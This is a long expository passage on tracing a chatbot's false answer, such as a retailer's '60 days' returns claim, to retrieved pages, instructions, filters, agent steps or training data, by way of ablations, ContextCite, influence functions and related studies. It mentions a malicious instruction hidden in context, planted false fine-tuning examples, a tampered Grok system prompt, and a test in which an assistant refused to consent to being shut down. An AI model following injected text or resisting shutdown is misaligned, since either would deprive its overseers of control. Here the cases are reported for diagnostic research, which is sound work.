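Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test in September 2026 with a control. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 500 questions from each of four collections, and required exactly one citation per sentence. They copied four consecutive words from a sentence into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for it, then checked whether the citation for that same sentence moved. The effect of the planting is

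P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | no words planted)

For this version of the test, the second term is zero. Without the four words, the input is identical to the original, and because the model is set to pick the most likely token each time, it gives its original answer, which did not cite that passage. The control matters more when the words are planted in a passage that the model already cites for a different sentence. With nothing planted, the model cited that passage somewhere in its answer 100% of the time, so the 79 to 90% rate with the words planted doesn't show that they caused the citation.

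In the main test, the model changed its citation for 14.0% and 14.8% of sentences in two collections based on Wikipedia, 9.1% in a third, and 2.9% in a collection of web pages. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary, although the article was still available.

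These rates are far below 57%, and the control cannot explain the difference because it subtracts nothing here. The model, the prompt and the choice of words all differed, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, not only those in which the model repeated the planted phrase. They also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web pages. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven percentage points.

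A moved citation is harder to interpret. Khan and Bhuyan concede that the doctored passage does contain the words, so a model told to answer from the passages might be following instructions when it cites that one. The experiment also doesn't directly test the retailer's argument, because the model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. It shows that word matching can decide where a citation goes, but not how often the answer itself comes from the weights.

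van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the difference inside a model, Llama-3.1-8B. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied pieces of the model's internal calculations from one run into the other, to see which pieces changed its preference between opening a citation and ending the sentence. The decision depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in both the document and the question. The model's internal representation of its own answer, which ought to matter a great deal if it cites what it used, was not among the most decisive parts.

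They could also change how the model cited without much effect on its answers. When they amplified the responsible components by 20%, over 90% of the missing citations appeared and the answers stayed about as accurate. Weakening a set of components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations and slightly reduced accuracy. This fits the idea that the model produces its answers and its citations by partly separate processes. But the pair did not map how the model produces its answers, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. They also studied only one small model, which was mostly given a single document. Investigators can't yet use this work to tell faithful citations from unfaithful ones.

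For now, the content of a claim is often the better clue to its source. If the assistant had repeated an error found only on the old page, such as a misspelt street in the returns address, it almost certainly read that page or a copy of it. A claim that first appeared after the model's training ended, like Germain's championship, also almost certainly came from a page the assistant read. "60 days" has neither feature, so the retailer's objection stands until someone removes the page and runs the query again.

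## Rerunning the system with one part changed

To answer the retailer's objection, an investigator deletes the old page from a copy of the document store and runs the customer's query again. The same kind of component ablation works for every other part of the system. The investigator runs the query many times with and without the change and compares how often the false claim appears:

effect of the change = P(claim | original system) − P(claim | one part changed)

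If the unchanged system gave the false answer "60 days" in 60 of 200 runs, and the system without the old page never gives it in another 200, the new rate is probably below 2%, and the page was a but-for cause of nearly all the false answers. If the rate fell only to 10%, about a third of the false answers would have appeared anyway, and no rerun could show whether the customer's was one of them. Small samples can also mislead. Even if the page made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between six false answers in 20 runs and two in 20 almost a quarter of the time.

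The unchanged reruns also have to match the original run, and they can agree with one another without matching it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, then restored five copies of each with the same random seed. The copies always agreed with one another, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states, and in 20 when the tools failed more often. The saved files had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers restored that too, every copy matched the original run. The test used no language model, so it gives no error rate for chatbots, but an investigator should at least check that an unchanged rerun retrieves the passages shown in the log, in the same order.

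### Six changes and what they imply

The tests below start with the documents, which are usually the easiest part to change. Each test starts from the original system so that only one change is in effect at a time.

| Change | If the false claim disappears | If it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the correct document | The model lacked it; suspect the retriever, or whoever should have published the page | The model ignores the document, or something else outweighs it |
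| Remove the misleading documents | They were a but-for cause | Another passage, the instructions or the weights can also produce the claim |
| Remove all documents | The claim needed at least one of them | The weights or the instructions are enough |
| Swap the model | The error depended on the original model | Other models make the same error with this input |
| Restore the default instructions | The deployer's instructions were a but-for cause | The claim does not depend on them |
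| Switch off the filters | A filter put the claim there | The draft already contained it |

In the returns case, the log shows that the current page was already in the model's input, so the first test, supplying that page, would change little. The decisive test for the retailer is to remove the old page and rerun the system.

Removing both pages tests whether the weights could have supplied the figure. If the assistant still writes 60 days, they could have, but they may not have done so when the model also had the old page. If the page and the weights were each enough to produce the figure, removing either alone would change nothing. If the assistant stops writing 60 days, its weights may still contain the figure, because the retailer has told it to answer only from the shop's own pages and it may decline to answer without them.

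If another model, given the same two pages, writes 30 days every time, that is good evidence against the developer, because it shows that a model could have read the pages correctly. The comparison is fair only if the retailer could have bought that model at the time. It also covers only one question, and the replacement might do worse on others.

### Why length and position must match

Deleting the old page removes the figure 60, but it also shortens the input and moves the current page to the top. Any of these changes could alter the answer. To separate them, the investigator replaces the old page with a harmless one of the same length, such as the shop's delivery information. If the model stops answering "60 days" after a plain deletion but gives that answer again when the harmless page comes first, it was probably making little use of whatever came second and answering from its weights.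 The old page would still be a but-for cause in the plain sense, but the developer would have much more to explain. Reversing the two policy pages tests the search company's ranking in a similar way.

Extra text can make an answer worse even when it includes the right passage. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the retriever found the source for 73% of questions when it returned two passages and 83% when it returned five. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 46% with two passages to 48% with three, then fell to 37% with five. The model was small and old, and the longest inputs nearly reached its input limit, so current models probably suffer less. Still, an investigator who supplies the correct document by adding several pages may make the answer worse for reasons unrelated to the pages' content.

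### Removing many passages at random

The returns case has two pages, but an assistant may read dozens of passages. Removing them one at a time is slow, and it can miss a cause that appears in two of them. If an old FAQ also contained the 60-day figure, deleting either document alone might change nothing, because the assistant could still read the other.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, remove passages at random instead. Their method keeps or drops each passage with equal probability and records how likely the model now is to write the original statement. It doesn't let the model compose a new answer. After a few dozen rounds, it fits a simple formula to the results:

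log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here p is the probability of the original statement, and each v is 1 if the method kept that passage and 0 if it dropped it. The weight w is the passage's score, an estimate of how much its presence raises the odds of the statement. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero because usually only a few passages matter. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for an article of 98 sentences. If two documents both mention 60 days, some rounds would drop both and show their combined influence, but dividing that influence between them is a separate problem.

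The scores identify passages that caused a statement, whether or not they support it. If the current policy had read "30 days, or 60 for members" and the model had overlooked the condition, ContextCite should point to that page, but a checker looking for support would find none there. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models and three collections of texts. ContextCite predicted the effects of removing passages better than similarity measures did. When they hid a malicious instruction in the text, the instruction received the highest score more than 95% of the time.

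Later methods try to reduce the computation this takes. *AttriBoT* (2024) returns to removing one passage at a time but uses shortcuts, such as running a smaller model in place of the real one. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) predicts the effect of a removal from the model's attention weights, the numbers that govern how much each word draws on the others. These shortcuts suit a company that wants scores for every answer. In a dispute over a single answer, the investigator has time to remove the highest-scoring passages and see what the model writes. Direct removal may be the only option anyway, because the shortcuts need the model's internal probabilities or attention weights, which a supplier may not disclose.

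ContextCite scores what the generator used but doesn't cover the retriever. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues, 2026) scores both with a toolkit called RAG-E. For the retriever, RAG-E estimates how much each word contributed to the match between question and document. Nouns and names made up about half or more of the most influential words, which may help explain why a retriever gives two versions of a returns policy similar scores. For the generator, RAG-E estimates each document's Shapley value, which is its average contribution across every order in which the documents could be added. Ten documents have 1,024 possible subsets, so the toolkit tests 100 and approximates the rest.

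The retriever and the generator often ranked documents differently. Depending on the models and the question set, the retriever's first choice was outside the generator's top three for between 16% and 78% of questions, and the document that the generator relied on most was outside the retriever's top three for between 15% and 83%. A page at the top of the log may have caused the error, but its rank is weak evidence that the model used it. A difference in ranking isn't necessarily a fault, since a generator may be right to ignore a poor first choice. Randl and colleagues used three open models of modest size and passages that averaged under 100 words. When they shuffled the passages, the models' reliance on each one depended on its content rather than its position, so keeping positions the same between runs may matter less for short inputs than for long ones.

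### Two repairs to 1,190 failures

These methods explain why a model wrote what it did, but an investigator also wants to know what would have made the answer right. *What Would Fix This RAG Failure?* (Du, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, using a procedure called Pair-ID to test two repairs, separately and together, on the same failed answers. The questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, and their makers marked the passages that a correct answer needs. From 11,105 failures of a small model, Qwen3-4B, Du chose 1,200 by a rule fixed in advance, and 1,190 of them failed again on a rerun.

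One repair adds the necessary passages that the retriever had missed. The other deletes passages that a separate program has judged irrelevant. Crossing the two gives four versions of the input, as in this example, where the question is where the creator of the television programme *Call for Help* works:

| | Irrelevant passages kept | Irrelevant passages deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing passages not added** | LockerGnome (wrong) | TechTV (wrong) |
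| **Missing passages added** | LockerGnome (wrong) | TWiT.tv (right) |

The model needed the missing passages but could use them only once the irrelevant ones were removed. An investigator who tried only one repair at a time would have wrongly concluded that neither set of passages mattered.

| Response to the repairs | Failures |
|---|---|
| Still wrong after every edit | 769 |
| Repaired by adding the missing passages | 152 |
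| Repaired by deleting irrelevant passages | 128 |
| Repaired only by both together | 89 |
| Repaired by either | 25 |
| Inconsistent: an edit that worked alone failed in combination | 27 |

Du could run all four versions for only 600 of the failures. In the other 590, the model already had every passage it needed, so Du tested only deletion. Du's counts imply that 288 of the 769 failures that stayed wrong came from the first group and 481 from the second. The edits therefore repaired about half of the failures where the retriever had missed something, but fewer than one in five where it had missed nothing. The lower rate points towards the model, though it doesn't explain why a model errs when it has good documents. Some of the 769 may also have other explanations, because the program may have failed to remove a harmful passage and the grading, which accepted only listed answers, may have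 marked some correct answers wrong.

Du also tested whether the repairs worked because of their content. As controls in a separate sample, Du added unrelated passages in place of the missing ones, and replaced the irrelevant passages with other text of equal length instead of deleting them. Adding the missing passages repaired 22 percentage points more failures than its control, and deleting the irrelevant ones repaired 10 points more. In the main sample, which had no such controls, the two repairs fixed 33% and 14% of failures. Because the samples differ, the gap between these figures doesn't show how much length and position contributed, but the content clearly had an effect.

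Du trained programs to predict which edits would work, using only the question, the full set of passages and the wrong answer from the original run. The best program predicted the full pattern correctly for 63.7% of failures, slightly below the 64.6% it would have scored by always guessing that no edit works. For now, this is reason to doubt a confident diagnosis based on the log alone. The programs did somewhat better than chance on individual edits, so the log contains some useful information, and a stronger program might extract more of it.

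The effect of the repairs also depended on the model. Du repeated the experiment on 600 of the questions with four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Adding the missing passages corrected 33% of Qwen's eligible failures but only 10% of Mistral's. Among the failures that could be tested in all four versions, any two models showed the same pattern in only 54% to 69% of the cases both had got wrong. For example, all four models initially failed to name Venice as the birthplace of an Italian Baroque composer. Either repair alone corrected the answer for three of them, but Mistral answered correctly only when Du added the missing passages.

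Whether an error counts as a "retrieval failure" therefore depends on the model as well as the question. If the developer has withdrawn the model that answered the coat question, tests on its successor show only how the successor behaves. Du's rates may not hold for large commercial models, which Du didn't test. Du also had the advantage of knowing which passages were missing, though a retailer investigating its own returns policy would usually know that too.

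### Swapping parts and adding up the gains

Companies also change components to diagnose a system in general. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, ran 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had sent to the finance ministry through 12 combinations of three retrievers, two rerankers and two models, and compared the answers with those of government experts. Answers tended to be better when the ranking was better, but worse when the retriever found more of the relevant laws. These are correlations across whole configurations, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own, but they are still a reason not to assume that a weaker retriever caused a particular error.

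Gains from separate tests may not add up either. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) measured three improvements to a retrieval system one at a time. Based on those separate gains, combining the improvements should have raised the quality of the search results by 47%, but it rose by only 17%. The techniques partly fixed the same problems, so once one was in place the others had less to fix. Separate gains did roughly add up for how well answers kept to the documents. An investigator might find that removing the old page prevents 90% of the false answers and that swapping the model prevents 80%. These figures can't be shares of the blame, because they add up to more than 100%.

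Repairs can also test a diagnosis. Leung and colleagues used a program to attribute each of 832 errors to one stage of the system, then repaired the stages before the model to which it had attributed the most errors. They cut documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, and the number of errors fell to 534. Errors attributed to the model, which they had not changed, rose from 272 to 288. So the program was useful for deciding what to fix, even though it often disagreed with human annotators about individual errors. Because the team made several changes together, the result doesn't show which change helped or what caused any one answer.

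### The deployer's instructions and filters

Users rarely see the deployer's instructions, but a single changed line can affect the answer to every question. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement on X the next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the Grok response bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said the change had circumvented its code review and violated its internal policies. The company promised to publish Grok's instructions on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

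xAI did not publish reruns with the old and new instructions, so the explanation rests largely on its word. The pattern does fit. The remarks appeared suddenly under questions that had nothing in common, which would be hard to explain by a bad document or a gap in the training data. A rerun with the previous instructions and the same model would be a simple way to confirm it. For xAI, which both developed and deployed Grok, the result would not move the blame to another company. For a retailer that uses someone else's model, it would.

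In the returns case, an instruction to follow the document could be part of the cause, as it often was in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments. The investigator can restore the model's default instructions and see whether the rate of 60-day answers falls. But removing everything the retailer wrote may also lead the model to answer from its weights, so it is better to change one line at a time.

Checking a filter often doesn't require a rerun. If the log contains both the draft and the displayed text, the investigator can compare them to see whether the filter introduced the 60 days. If the log contains only the displayed text, the investigator switches the filter off and reruns the query. Switching it off cannot reveal that the filter missed a mistake it should have caught, because the answer is the same either way. To test for that, the investigator would have to give the false draft to a filter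 that checks dates.

### Systems that search in several steps

Many assistants now work as agents, which choose their own actions. One might look up the customer's order, search for the kind of coat she bought, and then look for the policy that applies. If it finds the wrong coat, it will search for the wrong policy, and the later steps may look faulty even though they only follow from that mistake.

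*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, an early benchmark for finding the step at fault in 184 failures by teams of AI agents. It uses a but-for test, in which the decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. Three expert annotators applied the test by reading the logs, and nobody reran the teams with the step corrected. The work took the annotators 84 hours, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

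Results have improved since. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports 71.2% accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 55.2% in identifying the exact step, on the part of the benchmark where software had assembled the teams. But high scores on such tests can have a trivial explanation. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always naming the last step was right 88% and 96% of the time on two sets of failed customer-service runs.

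A more reliable way to know what caused a failure is to introduce the error deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes a successor called Who&When Pro, which starts from successful runs, inserts one error into each and keeps only those that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, though *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of them have more than one acceptable answer about the cause.

Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, did something similar for agents that search, with a benchmark called AgenticRAG-FP. They corrupted the results of one search at a known step, let the agent carry on, and asked four diagnosers to find the step. In the harder version, they changed a single fact in a passage that was otherwise relevant. The agents often recovered, answering correctly in about 70% of runs with a fault at step one or two and 27% with a fault at step three.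 For the 51 runs that failed after such a fault at step two, the diagnosers scored as follows:

| Diagnoser | How it chooses a step | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Blames the earliest step whose passages lack the words of the right answer | 0.00 |
| Model as judge | Reads the record and names the earliest mistake | 0.49 |
| Repair, later steps frozen | Repeats one search on clean documents, keeps the other steps and forces a new answer | 0.59 |
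| Repair, later steps rerun | Repeats one search on clean documents and lets the agent continue | 0.14 |

All four diagnosers had the right answer to the question. Someone investigating a known false statement may also have the right answer, but a company monitoring live answers would not. The coverage method's zero is weak evidence about step two, because the method almost always attributes the error to step one. The gap between the judge's results and the frozen repair's could easily be due to chance.

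It is more surprising that the repair that reruns the later steps did poorly, since it seems closest to testing what would have happened without the fault. In one example, the agent had to name the president of the new country that had set up a truth commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The agent had correctly worked through Indonesia and East Timor to Francisco Guterres. The team then replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" in the results of step two, and the agent replied that it could not find the president's name. The frozen repair identified step two, but the judge selected step three, and the coverage method and the full rerun selected step one.

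A likely reason is that the full rerun tries the earliest step first and stops as soon as the answer comes out right. When the agent continues from step one, it repeats the second search in clean documents, which removes the planted error. The error is then attributed to step one, although nothing was wrong with that step. Freezing the later steps avoids this, but if step one really was at fault, the later searches still reflect its mistake, and repairing step one alone may not help.

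An obvious control is to restart from the same step without repairing anything. Pothuru and colleagues leave such a control to future work, but Canale and Soulis (2026) build one into their scoring in *ReplayRCA*. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the agent finish the run five times. They then subtract the success rate they get when they put the agent's original action back at the same point. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also reruns an agent from a chosen step and measures how the outcomes change, but its tests used only artificial examples with known causes.

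The tasks in ReplayRCA come from the back office of a simulated online shop, and in some of them the agent must pick the current compensation policy over an outdated one. Each of thirteen models proposed one correction for each of 62 failures, and was told that the run had failed but not why. The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, raised the agent's success rate by 51 percentage points more than the control did. The leading models scored too close together to rank reliably, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

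The method depends on restoring the simulated shop exactly, which a deployer whose assistant searches the live web usually can't do. Canale and Soulis also point out that a correction can work without fixing the earliest cause. If an assistant looked up the wrong coat at step one, someone could still correct the answer at step three by pasting in the right policy. The rerun would show that a change at step three could prevent the false statement, even though the mistake began at step one.

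## Tracing a false statement to the training data

If the assistant still writes "60 days" in most runs after the investigator has removed both policy pages and ruled out the instructions, the figure must come from the weights. The investigator will then want to know which training text it came from. If the model learned it from an old copy of the retailer's policy page, the developer has a fair excuse, because the page was accurate when the developer collected it. The developer would have a weaker excuse if the source was a forum post by a customer who misremembered the policy.

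Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples made a model produce an output. An investigator can search the training text for the claim, retrain the model without the suspect documents, or use an influence function to estimate the effect of retraining without them. These methods measure different things and often identify different documents.

### Searching for the words

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the complete training text of its OLMo models, so anyone can search it for a claim. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's search tool. The tool finds stretches of a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training text, keeps the long and unusual ones, and shows the documents that contain them. It can search trillions of tokens in seconds because it uses a sorted index, much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary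 without reading every page.

A match proves only that the model had a chance to learn the wording from that document, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matches as causes. A search for "60 days" would match an enormous number of pages about visas, mortgages and other shops, but it would miss a page that gives the limit as "two months". The search works best on long, unusual text, such as an invented name or a misquotation with a distinctive error. Finding no match can also be informative. If the retailer's name never occurs in the training text, the model can't have learned the policy from the retailer's website, and it may have generalised from other shops whose pages were all accurate.

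### Retraining without the suspects

The but-for test for a training document is to retrain the model without it and see whether the false claim disappears. No developer will retrain a large commercial model to settle a dispute over one false statement, but researchers do this with small models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and tested them on simple facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact a model had learned, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, and for less common names also the sentences that mentioned only one. Then they trained a second model on the remaining text. The model trained on Wikipedia knew about 660 of the 3,221 facts for which the text contained reasonable evidence. The second model lost 261 of these but still knew roughly 60%, without the sentences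 most likely to have taught them.

Blind guessing can't explain the facts that survived deletion, because a fact counted as known only if the model picked the right answer from a list averaging about 32 names, in three different phrasings. The filter may have missed sentences that used a nickname, or the model may have worked the answer out from related text. Deletion also affected answers to other questions. A second model, trained on text without "Warsaw", correctly named Prague as the Czech capital where the first had got it wrong, apparently because a plausible wrong answer had been removed.

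A developer could therefore remove every page that gives the retailer's limit as 60 days, retrain, and still get 60 days. This would not rule out the pages as a cause of the original error, since other text may have been enough to produce the same answer without them. A single retraining is also weak evidence, whichever answer the new model gives. Models trained on the same text from different random starting points differ somewhat, so the investigator would need to compare several models trained with the pages and several trained without them.

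### The influence function, step by step

An influence function estimates the result of retraining a model without actually retraining it. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The method relies on the loss, a number that is high when the model predicts an example badly. For text, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the words. L(z, θ) is the loss on example z when the model has weights θ, and R(θ) is the average loss over all n training examples. The goal of training is to find the weights that minimize R.

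1. Let one training example z count slightly more than the others, by an amount ε. Training now minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).
2. At the bottom of a valley the ground is level, so at the new minimum the slopes must cancel out: ∇R + ε ∇L(z) = 0. The symbol ∇, the gradient, stands for the list of slopes, one for each weight.
3. At the old minimum, ∇R was zero. If the weights move a small distance Δ from there, ∇R becomes approximately HΔ, where H (the Hessian) is a table of curvatures that records how fast the slopes change. So HΔ + ε ∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z).
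4. This move changes the loss on the statement under investigation by roughly its own slope times the distance moved:

change in test loss ≈ −ε ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The rightmost term in the formula, the gradient of the training loss, gives the direction in which the example pushes the weights. The inverse curvature then determines how far they move, since the rest of the data constrains them more in some directions than in others. The gradient of the test loss shows whether that movement makes the false statement more or less likely. Removing the example corresponds to ε = −1/n.

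For example, a toy model might have a single weight, which is its prediction of the number of days. The loss is the squared error, and the training set has five pages, four that give 30 days and one that gives 60. The average, 36, minimizes the training loss. The curvature is 2, and the gradient of the loss on the test statement "60 days" is 2 × (36 − 60) = −48.

| | Remove the page with 60 | Remove one page with 30 |
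|---|---|---|
| Gradient of training loss | 2 × (36 − 60) = −48 | 2 × (36 − 30) = 12 |
| Estimated change in test loss | (−48 × ½ × −48) / 5 = +230.4 | (−48 × ½ × 12) / 5 = −57.6 |
| Actual change after retraining | +324 | −69.8 |

A rise in the loss means the model has become less likely to answer 60, so the page with 60 made the false answer more likely and the pages with 30 made it less likely. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) calls the first kind of influence positive and the second negative.

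The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because removing one page in five is a large change. With 800 pages that state 30 and 200 that state 60, the estimate for removing a single page with 60 is 1.152 and the true value is 1.154. But the estimates for all 200 such pages add up to only 230, while deleting them all would raise the loss by 324. Influence scores for single documents are therefore a poor guide to the combined effect of a group, and a widespread falsehood usually comes from a group of documents.

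The formula gives the change in how likely this model would be to write this sentence if one document had slightly more or less weight in training. It doesn't show who first made the claim or whether the document contains it.

The method works well in the simple settings it was designed for. Koh and Liang repeatedly removed images from the training data of a program that reads handwritten digits and retrained it. The resulting changes closely matched those the method had predicted. They also trained a program to predict which diabetic patients would return to hospital, after deleting most of the young children from the records so that three of the four who remained were readmissions. The program then made wrong predictions for many other children. For one such mistake, those four children had influence scores 30 to 40 times as large as the next highest among about 20,000 patients. All four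 records were accurate, so even a correct trace can lead to training data that contains no error.

### Approximations for a large model

A language model breaks most of the formula's assumptions. Its developer stops training before the loss reaches a minimum, and there may be many equally good minima. A full curvature table for 52 billion weights would also have more than 10²¹ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless calculated influence scores for a model of that size at Anthropic by taking several shortcuts. It treated the model's layers as independent and replaced each layer's curvature table with a combination of much smaller ones, a method known as EK-FAC. It left out the attention weights. It also searched only a fraction of the training text, so it probably missed documents more influential than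 those it found.

Another shortcut changes what the score measures. To keep the arithmetic stable, Grosse and colleagues used a substitute for H that never curves downwards. The resulting score estimates what would happen if someone nudged the finished model towards a document while holding its weights and other outputs close to their current values. They checked that their scores estimate this effect accurately, but did not test how well it matches the document's effect during training.

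In one test, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the training passage that most influenced the answer was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's crew must leave the computer Hal behind. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top passages were about colonial bishops and Israeli coalition politics, and shared little with the answer beyond words such as "continue" and "existing". Influence was generally spread over many passages. A passage's influence fell to almost nothing unless the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. A page that began "60 days is the time limit for returning a coat" might therefore score close to zero for the customer's question.

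Because influence is spread so widely, deleting the top-scoring documents can have little effect. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Coalson and others on toxic language in a small model. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by a tenth at most. Removing half of them cut it by a third but damaged the model's general ability. Suppressing about 2% of the tokens, chosen with more refined scores, cut toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level. Much of the harmful material was in short stretches of otherwise ordinary documents.

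Some newer methods follow the training run step by step, so they don't have to assume that it reached a minimum. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these methods usually assume a simpler update rule than the one developers use. For a small GPT-2 model, using the real rule raised the rank correlation between the estimated effects and those from actual retraining from 0.37–0.48 to 0.73–0.84. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the correlation ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, depending on how fast the model learned. The calculation requires the complete training log, which only the developer has for a commercial model.

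### Stating a claim and teaching it

Researchers who trace facts to training text found early on that the document stating a fact is often not the one that most influences the model's output. In *Towards Tracing Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (2022), Akyürek and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested how well several methods found the training examples that contained them. BM25, a decades-old formula that search engines use to match words, did best. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues got a similar result with a far larger model in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). BM25 was better at finding passages that stated a fact, but their own gradient-based method was better at finding passages that affected whether the model produced it.

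Sindlinger and colleagues examined what the influential sentences contain, using only facts that the model had lost when they deleted the relevant text. That loss gave them good reason to think the text had taught the model those facts. Even so, for the Wikipedia model, only 19% of the ten most influential sentences per fact mentioned both names in the fact. Another 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which scored highly partly because the calculation gives extra weight to a name in a very short text. These scores are not necessarily mistakes, because frequent mentions of Paris may well make a model more likely to answer "Paris" to any question about a capital.

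In the returns case, an influence score might lead to another shop's page with a 60-day policy, or to pages that use the phrase "within 60 days" about something else. To find who wrote the false claim, an investigator should search the training data for its wording. Influence scores are better for finding what shaped the model's answer, but they are easy to misread as accusations. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to "unwarranted blame".

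### A hundred planted errors

The most impressive successes in tracing come from fine-tuning. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (October 2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 false examples with 900 ordinary ones and fine-tuned three models on them. The false examples gave the symbol for silver as Na, which is sodium, in one version of the test and replaced Canada with Korea in the other. The models repeated the planted error in 78% to 87% of test questions, whereas models fine-tuned on clean examples never made it, so the planted examples as a group were clearly the cause.

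The team's method, RepT, compares each training example with the false answer using two sets of numbers from inside the model. The first set is the model's internal representation of the question when it starts to answer. The second is a gradient, which shows how that representation would have to change to make the first word of the answer more likely. Examples that resemble the false answer on both get high scores. Depending on the model and the error, 88% to 98% of RepT's top 100 were planted examples, compared with 28% to 43% for a standard influence function and the 10% that would be expected from picking at random.

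Tracing an error to pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of training, is much harder. In this experiment, 100 of the 1,000 examples were false, all 100 made the same substitution, and the investigators had the complete list. In pretraining, a false sentence may be one among billions, next to many true sentences on the same subject, and the model will have changed a great deal since it was trained on that sentence. The experiment is a better guide to disputes about fine-tuning. If the retailer had fine-tuned the model on a few thousand old customer-service chats, and some of them contained a promise of 60 days, a method like RepT would have a good chance of finding them.

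### Repetition, look-alikes and disagreement

Two evaluations from late 2026 test how far such methods can be trusted on less convenient data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CATT, a benchmark built from invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. The model could not have learned these facts in earlier training, so the team knew exactly which documents had taught them. They then varied one feature of the data at a time.

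When each fact appeared in only one document, TRAK, a widely used gradient-based method, ranked that document first about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, fewer than 10% of TRAK's top 50 were the right ones, and EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. A false claim that dozens of websites repeat in different words is therefore harder for these two methods to trace than one that appears once. Adding documents that had the same form as the question but were about another function reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25, which ranks documents by matching words, did well throughout, though the invented names made the right documents easier to find.

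Yu and colleagues found two reasons. The usual score averages over a whole document, although the evidence may lie in a few tokens. The usual loss also plays down tokens that the model already predicts with confidence:

∇L(usual) = (1 − p) ∇L(log-odds)

If the model has learned a fact so well that it gives the token stating it a probability p of 0.99, that token counts at only 1% of its full strength. Log-odds is an alternative loss without this weakness. Switching to it moved one document that taught a rule from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. Switching the loss and scoring only the strongest tokens in each document raised the share of right documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On an older benchmark, the team deleted the documents that EK-FAC ranked highest and retrained the model. Its factual accuracy fell by 46%, compared with 30% using the rankings from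 before the changes, so the new scores picked out more of the documents that mattered.

Different methods can also give conflicting answers about the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's judgement of similar meaning, or shared words. The rankings from gradients and from similar meaning had almost nothing in common. The paper also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Between different types of method, the predictions were right more than 65% of the time only when one method used shared words and the other used similar meaning.

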